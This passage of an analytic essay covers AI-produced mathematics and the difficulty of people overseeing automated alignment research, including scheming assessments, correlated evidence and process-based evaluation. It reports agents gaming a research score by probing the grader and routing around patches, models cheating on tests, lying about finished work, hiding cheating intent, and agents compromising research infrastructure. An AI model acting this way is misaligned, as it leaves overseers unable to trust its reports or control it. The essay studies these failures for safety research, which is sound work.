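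He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is some evidence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But an entry that didn't belong could go unnoticed, because the list would still contain everything it should.

OpenAI's October release shows the problem of having too many statements to read. It contained 722 papers, by Xena's count, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw it beside the paper could easily assume it did. Three papers without Lean code had to be retracted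 because of a sign error.

Reviewers may also need help from the company whose proof they are reviewing. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked Buzzard to look at the code, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores. Buzzard had been formalizing the theorem himself by a more modern route, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, so he was about as well qualified as anyone to review the code. He still lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access until the company provided it.

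### How much the machines have taken over

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count from early December 2026, a LessWrong author writing as djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results don't come only from searching for counterexamples.

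The count measures how fast famous problems are solved, but it shows little about what people did in each case. Disclosure doesn't settle that either, because a disclosed AI contribution might be a tidied paragraph or the entire proof. About half of new mathematics papers reported some AI contribution by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

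Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collected more than a thousand of Erdős's problems on a website. Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. AI companies then used the list as a benchmark. A Google DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 of the open problems, and it solved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Choosing a problem used to commit a mathematician to months of work. At that price, people can try hundreds, so the choice matters less, and Bloom's work on the wording probably matters more.

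Liam Price, who dropped out of university, has used publicly available models to get solutions to several Erdős problems. He says he can't verify them himself, so he and his collaborator Kevin Barreto look for mathematicians who can. The two also learned to search the literature. They had announced what they thought was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. A proof checker would not have caught this, because a proof can be valid without being new.

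Others are less careful. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI has proved the results, checked them and written them up. He says of such a paper that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

### Credit

Companies and mathematicians disagree about who should be listed as the author of such work. OpenAI listed itself as the author of the unit distance proof, while Anthropic lists Claude. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for people.

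The sharpest quarrel was over the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which OpenAI solved in September. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether the company had followed research directions from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied doing so, but later credited both men with concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the offer as a sign that the complaint had some basis. That inference seems hasty, because a company might make the same offer just to end a damaging argument.

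An author list is poor evidence of how much each person added to the work. It reflects who is entitled to claim a result and who has to answer for it. That accountability matters for oversight, because people who must answer for a proof have a reason to read it before putting their names on it.

### What is left for people

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. On this view, most of the work remains if nobody understands the proof. They also argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

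De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. By their definition, a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, so the Lean archive isn't one. This revives Tymoczko's argument about the four-colour theorem and has the same weakness. Even if we don't call the archive a proof, the Riemann hypothesis is still true, and mathematicians can now rely on it.

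In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. If those are the goals, an archive of machine-checked proofs meets them almost completely, since an engineer who uses a theorem doesn't need to know why it is true.

The two camps disagree less on practical questions than they appear to. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who have spent years promoting formal proof, welcome AI but are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

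It is less clear that explaining proofs will stay a human job. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch see a continuing role for people in interpretation and judgement, and some evidence supports them. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, says current AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that his own final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Alpöge released another proof in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Quanta Magazine reports that one mathematician called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Philip Engel, of the University of Illinois in Chicago, then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument.

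Others expect machines to take over explanation and the choice of problems too. They can point out that Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof within five days, and that Rubinstein used three AI systems to write his guide. Bad writing also seems easier to fix than an inability to prove theorems, and AI companies have had less reason to work on it. I don't expect machines' bad writing to give humans a lasting advantage.

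The mood among mathematicians is mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Noga Alon of Princeton has solved dozens of Erdős problems but has stopped trying to solve more. Van Doorn continues, and compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and has no use for a machine that plays better.

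### Whether understanding a result afterwards counts

The theorem would be just as secure if everyone had stopped reading about the Riemann proof on 21 November, once the statement and the checkers' verdicts were in. Whatever Rubinstein and his readers learn from the guide, they aren't adding to the result. They are hardly overseeing it either, since a mistake in the middle of the proof would have had to get past every checker first.

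When no formal checker has verified a proof, human understanding serves as oversight. The nine mathematicians who read the unit distance proof could tell it was right because they understood it, and whoever noticed the sign error in OpenAI's papers provided the same safeguard. Formal proof gradually replaces this oversight, until people only have to understand the statement being proved.

Understanding a proof can also help people find the next result. The mathematicians who extended the unit distance methods to sums and products could do so because they understood those methods. But people will add something this way only while they are better than machines at spotting where else an idea applies, and Alpöge's account of the theta lifts suggests that Claude is already good at this.

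The Fields medallists value understanding for its own sake. If the aim of mathematics is for people to understand it, a machine can't do the understanding for them, however good it becomes, just as it can't enjoy playing the piano in van Doorn's place. Understanding is probably the most durable human role in mathematics, but it offers the least protection against error. That is acceptable because Lean has already checked the proofs, so mathematicians can take years to understand the Riemann proof without anything going wrong in the meantime.

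## Where people sit in an automated alignment research loop

Alignment researchers have no program that can check their results the way a kernel checks a long mathematical proof, so anyone who wants to automate their work must also decide who will check it. Several alignment researchers have proposed a plan in which people make most of the difficult judgements at first. Later, people act more like a funding body, reading what others have found and deciding what to support next.

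### The plan

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed an early version of this loop in 2022. People would only need to build an AI system that was good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help align its successor, instead of working out how to align a superhuman system. Leike thought this was feasible partly because evaluating research is easier than producing it.

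Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) is about how developers could tell whether AI agents were fit to take over from human safety researchers. The reason for wanting this handover is the one Joe Carlsmith gave in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, that human researchers may be too slow to keep up.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a loop inspired by these proposals and examine how it could fail. They call the current AI system Agent N and the next, more capable one Agent N+1.

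1. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1.
2. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer releases Agent N+1.
4. Agent N+1 joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2, and people delegate more of the research to it.

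An automated alignment research loop can work only if the first agent is not scheming and each agent is close enough in ability to its successor to do the research that successor requires.

If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must cover more than hidden objectives. People must also estimate whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2, since an agent with no hidden objectives could still produce work that nobody can evaluate.

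Small risks add up over many rounds. If each assessment has a 98% chance of being right, provided the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 82%. The developer might not be able to correct a mistake in the following round, because a scheming agent would by then be helping to write the next assessment.

### From researcher to funding body

Bowkis and colleagues sketch an early and a late stage of automation. The table breaks both down into the five parts of the research loop.

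| Part of the loop | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People set the targets and broad directions | Agents propose new lines of research and new metrics, and people steer at a high level |
| Producing work | Agents improve methods against a metric, build test environments and monitor models | Agents do this and more |
| Checking | People judge whether a better score reflects better alignment | People evaluate finished research |
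| Interpreting | People judge how far results carry and put together the safety assessment | Agents increasingly put together the assessment, in terms that may be unfamiliar to people |
| Deciding what to do next | People judge whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient | People evaluate the agents' assessment and allocate resources |

In the early stage, people make most of the difficult judgements the assessment depends on, but agents already make many smaller ones. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. The person who later judges what the test shows relies on choices she didn't make and may never have seen.

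People don't always assemble the evidence well either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an assessment can rest implicitly on a survey of research staff, and cite one that Anthropic ran. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

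Bowkis and colleagues compare human overseers to a funding body, and the comparison describes the late stage well. A funder has power over researchers because it can refuse the next grant, but most of what it knows about the work comes from the people who did it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the overseers keep their causal power while their epistemic access weakens.

Real funders compensate by asking other experts to review the work. In the late stage, the best available experts might be more copies of the same agent. A funder who makes a mistake also rarely loses more than the grant, but people who wrongly accept a safety assessment may release a dangerous system.

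The most important change between the two stages may be who devises the metrics. In the early stage, agents compete for a score that people designed, and people can ask whether it measures the right thing. Once agents also design the scores, a subtle flaw in one will affect all the later research that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues cite the performance gap recovered, the score in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, as an example of an idea that agents would eventually come up with themselves, though in that experiment it still came from people.

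### What people supplied in the weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's experiment is a working piece of the early stage. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe it in full. The weak teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. On the main task, the models had to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The score compares three levels of accuracy:

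PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

For example, if the weak model were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers were right 80% of the time, a student that reached 75% after training on the weak model's answers would score 0.75.

The agents scored 0.97 and the two human researchers 0.23, partly because the agents had more time. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112. The people were also tuning four published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. So the comparison probably exaggerates the difference in skill. But the agents' work cost only about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, so a laboratory could easily buy more of it.

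People supplied the research question and the scoring method, and they deliberately chose a problem whose results a computer could grade. Wen and colleagues say that most alignment research can't be graded this way. The researchers also built the test data and tried to make it hard to game. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty in the coding data, so that a model couldn't guess the answer from how hard the problem looked.

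The researchers helped the nine agents a good deal by giving each a different broad starting direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with lower scores.

More detailed guidance didn't help. In preliminary trials, agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could organise their own work, because the workflow led them to run full experiments before testing whether an idea was plausible. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also made the results much worse. Several directions the researchers had expected to fail turned out well.

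The useful part of the human guidance seems to have been spreading the agents across different research directions, which takes little research judgement. In a later Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs good taste in choosing directions, or only enough variety.

None of the researchers predicted how the agents would game the score. The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a score back. For each of the five questions they were least sure about, agents submitted two sets of predictions that differed only on that question, and learned the answer from which set scored higher. In another case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever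 happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

The researchers patched the environment, and the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions worked only at an extreme limit of around ten in hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

A standard way to expose a shortcut is to test the method on somewhat different data, where the shortcut should stop working. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some shortcuts still worked on such data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets, as they did with the best chat method, which fell to 0.47 on coding.

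Their trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used a different method, which had scored 0.78 in the main experiment, and its half-point gain was within the noise. Methods from the Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues, on faults such as deception, transferred better. The best one still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it made models safer in conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool. So some of the agents' discoveries worked outside the setting where they were made, but people needed the extra tests to find out which ones.

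Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. That supports Leike's assumption, at least for a problem with a clear score. Wen and colleagues don't expect the methods to stay understandable if developers train agents only to get good results, and they suggest also training agents to do work that people can follow.

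### How much of the work AI leads

The most direct estimate for AI research as a whole, rather than one experiment, comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a person still supervises and approves the work. Anthropic's own models did the rating.

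The 26% is a poor measure of human oversight because level 4 includes both close reading and approval with little scrutiny. It measures how often people receive nearly finished work. It also covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so the share for alignment research could be quite different.

A model might be biased when it rates work by models in its own family, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". But rating errors could explain the whole increase only if they were very large and had changed a lot in six months.

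OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so this ratio doesn't measure the agents' share of the research. The company also says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

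OpenAI's figures offer some evidence of what people contribute. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The interventions may have been necessary, or some of the tasks might have succeeded without them. Finding out would require withholding intervention from a random sample of tasks.

High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, they paused a major form of training on the company's latest models intended for release after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause lasted two weeks while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

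Agents may soon take part in planning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's result rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes this as how often Claude "matched" the human's judgement, which leaves the figure's meaning unclear. If it is how often Claude's choice was better, people were already the weaker judges of what to try next in most of these cases. If it measures only agreement, it doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

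Outside evidence on the pace of this work is limited. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

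If the central estimate is right, AI is already speeding up the work that alignment researchers have to keep pace with, which strengthens Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research. But readers can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

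### Why testing leaves the assurance work to people

*Automation collapse* (2024), from the UK AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues also work, argues that judging AI-written research only by its results would save developers less work than it appears to. Under this approach, agents would invent training methods and people would test the resulting models, but nobody would need to understand the methods.

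The argument is that a developer who chooses an agent, an environment for it to work in and a set of tests, and who accepts whatever passes, has herself designed a procedure for producing safe AI. To trust the output, she needs good reason to believe that an unsafe model would fail the tests, just as she would if she had written the training method herself. An AI-written method checked only by experiment therefore "collapses" into a human-written scheme and deserves the same scrutiny.

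In the weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers could calculate one method's score of 0.97 only because they had the correct answers. Nobody would have the answers to questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A developer who wanted to use the method to let people supervise such a model would therefore have to argue that success with two small models predicts success with people and a much more capable system. She would still need that argument if agents invented many more methods. Wen and colleagues reach a related conclusion from practice, that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

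Limiting how hard the agents can search for a high score may well make the score more trustworthy, but someone still has to explain why that particular limit is enough.

Developers should therefore look for simpler schemes. Suppose the tests rely on an agent to design honeypots, staged situations that tempt a misaligned model to misbehave. If there is a good argument that the agent would find such situations whenever they exist, a much simpler program that rewrites prompts until a model misbehaves might also find them. A simpler scheme is easier to analyse and contain, and it may work with weaker models, so developers could start using it earlier.

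People can avoid the collapse by reading the agents' methods and checking the reasoning behind them, as Wen and colleagues did, but this gives them even more to judge. A commenter on *Automation collapse* adds that the developer would then need grounds for thinking that people accept only sound reasoning, especially when it is unlike anything they have read before. This seems right, so the developer would still have to argue that the people reading the agents' explanations are reliable, however much the agents explain.

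The argument is about the kind of assurance people must provide, but it doesn't establish how much labour this takes. A sound case for trusting one set of tests could cover thousands of methods, much as mathematicians can check thousands of proofs with one proof-checking kernel. The human work might then stay about the same while the research grew enormously. *Automation collapse* accepts that such a scheme could greatly speed up progress.

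The burden would also be light if the tests needed hardly any defence. A proof kernel comes close, because it can be trusted almost regardless of who wrote the proof. If researchers could define precisely what it means for a model not to be scheming, and prove that a given model met the definition, people would mainly have to check the definition. No one has an adequate definition, and even with one, proving that a large neural network met it would be extremely difficult.

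The conclusion would not hold if people could trust AI agents to know when their own safety research was right. *Automation collapse* sets this possibility aside because it would require more capable systems than plans for automated alignment usually assume. That reason is weaker now because agents have become far more capable since 2024, though being capable doesn't make them trustworthy. People would first have to decide that the agents deserved this trust, which is the handover that Clymer wrote about. They would then no longer have to provide assurance for each new method, but everything that followed would depend on their having judged the agents correctly.

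## Why alignment results are harder for people to check than proofs

Proof checkers can verify a mathematical proof, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system is aligned. People who check alignment research therefore have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgment could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to deceive them.

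### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument builds on Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so people can verify the result and experts agree about it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Hardly anyone could define what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, but people recognise one at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but if they all share the same misconception, the vote is no more accurate than a single reviewer.

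| Task | Kind | What settles whether someone did it well |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a chess game | Crisp | The rules |
| Proving a stated theorem | Crisp | A proof checker |
| Saying whether a photograph shows a bus | Fuzzy, easy to supervise | People who look at it |
| Saying what a paper's results imply | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise | Later research, sometimes decades later |
| Judging from tests whether the next AI system is scheming | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Nothing, before release |

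### What alignment proxies can show

Since researchers can't safely give a system real chances to do serious harm, they rely on measurable proxies for alignment. They test whether a model is honest, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and look for signs of deception in its internal activity. They also train "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate fault, and check whether their methods find it.

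Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to the real system. If a model answers honestly in 1,000 tests, it will probably answer honestly in the next test of the same kind, but it might still lie about something nobody can check. A method that detects a fault in a model organism might miss the same fault in a model that acquired it differently.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute describes the difficulty as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, a new drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the result may not carry over to people, and testing it directly on a patient may kill them.

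Developers who want more capable AI can move in steps from safe tests to riskier, more informative ones. To train a model to make money, they could let it manage a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a company, and a failure would cost money. Griffin suspects that alignment research may have no such intermediate steps. The direct test is to release a superintelligent system and see what happens, and the safe tests may not measure what people care about.

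### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five premises.

1. Automated alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment that shows low risk and is calibrated, so that a stated risk of 2% really means 2%.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. The two most important are deciding what the proxies show and combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.
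3. The research and the assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do the work.
4. These errors will probably be harder to spot in agents' research than in people's.
5. People can't count on trial and error to expose the mistakes, because they may release a dangerous system before they find them.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time. Training agents on human approval won't achieve that, because people will sometimes approve work that is wrong.

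The first premise just describes the plan's aim, which is demanding. Forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of past forecasts, but there will be few safety assessments, and people may never learn whether some of them were right.

The second premise rests mainly on argument. Researchers clearly depend on proxies, but it is less certain that they systematically misjudge them. Bowkis and colleagues point to the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The example shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but not how often they would be wrong about an AI system. More relevantly, Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work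 in their field is good, which means at least some of them must be misjudging it.

Direct evidence supports part of the third premise. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. They do this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

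These errors show that models produce misleading work, and more of it where checking is hard. But people caught all of them, so they don't show how much gets past a careful reviewer, and nobody can count unnoticed errors directly.

### Five reasons agents' errors may be harder to spot

The best-supported reason is optimisation pressure. If developers train agents on human approval, they train away the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones that reviewers miss. Carlsmith cites a similar result from Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it meant to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention but went on cheating. The pressure would be weaker if developers trained agents to imitate human researchers instead of training them on human approval.

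Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. This mistake would be easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check.

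An image-recognition experiment found that people and machines complement each other when their mistakes differ, but the people in it classified every picture themselves. Someone who reviews a finished paper looks for the kinds of mistakes she has learned to expect rather than repeating the research, so she is more likely to miss unfamiliar ones. To benefit from making different mistakes than the machine, she would have to work out her own answer first, which takes much longer.

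Copies of one model are also likely to make similar mistakes because they share weights and training data, whereas scientists in different laboratories make different mistakes and criticise one another. In the image-recognition experiment, the mistakes of two different programs were only about as closely correlated as those of two people. But copies of a single model are almost certainly more alike than that, and Anthropic's undirected research agents did converge on a few approaches.

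The volume of research makes the remaining errors harder to find. Agents can produce far more papers than people can, so an assessment may draw on much more evidence, with more hidden connections within it and less time for people to read each paper.

Finally, an alignment solution for superhuman AI might depend on arguments that people can't follow. It might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an agent has learned from vast amounts of data and can't explain. In alignment research this is still speculation, since researchers understood what Anthropic's agents had done. Mathematicians already face this problem with the Riemann proof, but they have a kernel to check it.

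Research by AI agents is also easier to review in some ways. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which human scientists rarely have time to do. Replication would expose flukes and careless errors, but copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

### Ten papers that agree

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose that before anyone has studied the next system, there is a 20% chance that it is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Agents then write ten papers, each with a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming.

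Suppose a safe system always gives a reassuring result and a scheming one does so half the time. If the ten papers are independent, a scheming system would give reassuring results in all of them with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The odds of scheming then fall to 1 in 4,096, or about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a theory about what drives models' behaviour, the persona selection model. If the assumption is false, the results would look reassuring anyway, whatever the system is like. The probability that a scheming system passes all ten is then

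0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 by 0.101 gives about 0.025, so the probability of scheming is about 2.5%. This is a hundred times the figure for independent papers.

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
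| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

The second ten papers barely reduce the risk, and no number of further papers of the same kind could bring it below about 2.4%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. One additional paper that also favours safety by 2 to 1, but doesn't depend on the assumption, would halve the risk to about 1.2%. If the original ten had relied on two unrelated assumptions, five papers on each, the risk would be only 0.4%.

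A reviewer who examined the ten papers one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the conclusion they support together is wrong. A formal proof doesn't have this problem, because its conclusion is valid if every step is, no matter how many steps there are or how many the same author wrote.

In practice, nobody would know that the right figure for the assumption was 10%. If it were 1%, the final risk would be about 0.3%, so the assessment depends heavily on a number that someone has to guess. The problem is worse if nobody realises that the papers share an assumption, because people would then treat them as independent.

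Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents, the human reviewers and common research methods. The links between errors can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. If the next model learned to do that, all of their conclusions would become unreliable at once.

Engineers who assess the safety of other systems have proposed a partial remedy, Bayesian belief networks, which map how one uncertainty depends on another. These help only with connections somebody has thought of. Another option is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which are easier to combine. But if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its choice.

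### When trial and error comes too late

Physicists eventually gave up the aether because they could test for it, and their mistake did no great harm in the meantime. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI research. If an agent misleads a team trying to build a more capable model, the training run fails and the team tries again, but if it misleads them about whether a model is safe, they may not get a second attempt.

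The alignment researcher John Wentworth made an earlier version of this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He reasons that if people can solve alignment by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, they will probably survive anyway, so research should concentrate on the cases where that approach fails. His argument is a reason to work on those cases, but it doesn't make them more likely.

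Trial and error still works for current systems, as OpenAI's pause in training in July showed. The fifth premise is about more capable systems, which might do irreversible damage before anyone reacted, so it rests on argument. Griffin thinks much depends on how gradually models improve. If they improve gradually, a fault may appear in a mild form while people can still correct it. This is less reassuring about scheming, because a system that hides its aims would try not to give such a warning.

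### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith's main reply is that people can judge research in ways other than reading it. They can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking at who wrote it and how others reviewed it, which he calls process-focused evaluation.

Most real judgements combine examining the output with assessing whoever produced it. A detective may believe Bob's detailed and consistent alibi partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent one that good. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. An employer's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss deliberately hidden bugs. That review could be good enough if she has reason to trust her programmers.

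For AI agents, evidence about the process could come from how they behave on easier problems. If people can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they could train an agent on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on level 3. They could also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Carlsmith thinks such methods could be very powerful if the agent isn't scheming. A scheming agent could behave well on level 2 in order to be trusted on level 3.

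Bowkis and colleagues agree that this is one of the most promising approaches, but point out that nobody can confirm the prediction for tasks that people can't grade. One of their examples is training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn their flaws instead.

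Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they interpret experiments, test predictions, or check mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test it.

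He classes much of alignment research as normal science, including experiments that provoke models into deception or trace how they reach an answer. People have a good record of judging work like this. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He is much less optimistic about conceptual work, where disagreements tend to persist.

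This is a good reply to any claim that people can't check alignment research at all. Other researchers can test the answers that most individual experiments give. But those answers are about the models in the experiment, and a safety assessment has to cover the next model. Carlsmith accepts that such an assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. So people may be able to check most of the research quite well and still struggle with the judgement that determines whether to release the system. He hopes that agents doing empirical work would also help by testing better ways for people to evaluate the conceptual work.

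### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike gives a more general reason for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that in most fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build.

His example from research is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12, split among four reviewers. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time. The reviewers clearly do better than chance, but they may share the same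 biases, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

Leike also gives exceptions, where checking something can be harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else forged it. A malicious agent could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

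Wentworth objected to the general claim in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion of Leike's plan. An AI that searches for proposals people will like also searches, in effect, for proposals that fool them. He argued that only a tiny fraction of all the ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals would actually be good.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that the same is true of documents people might write, yet people still write good ones. Wentworth replied that a person can observe her own thinking and trust the process that led to her proposal. Here Wentworth is making the same distinction as Carlsmith, and a numerical example shows why it matters.

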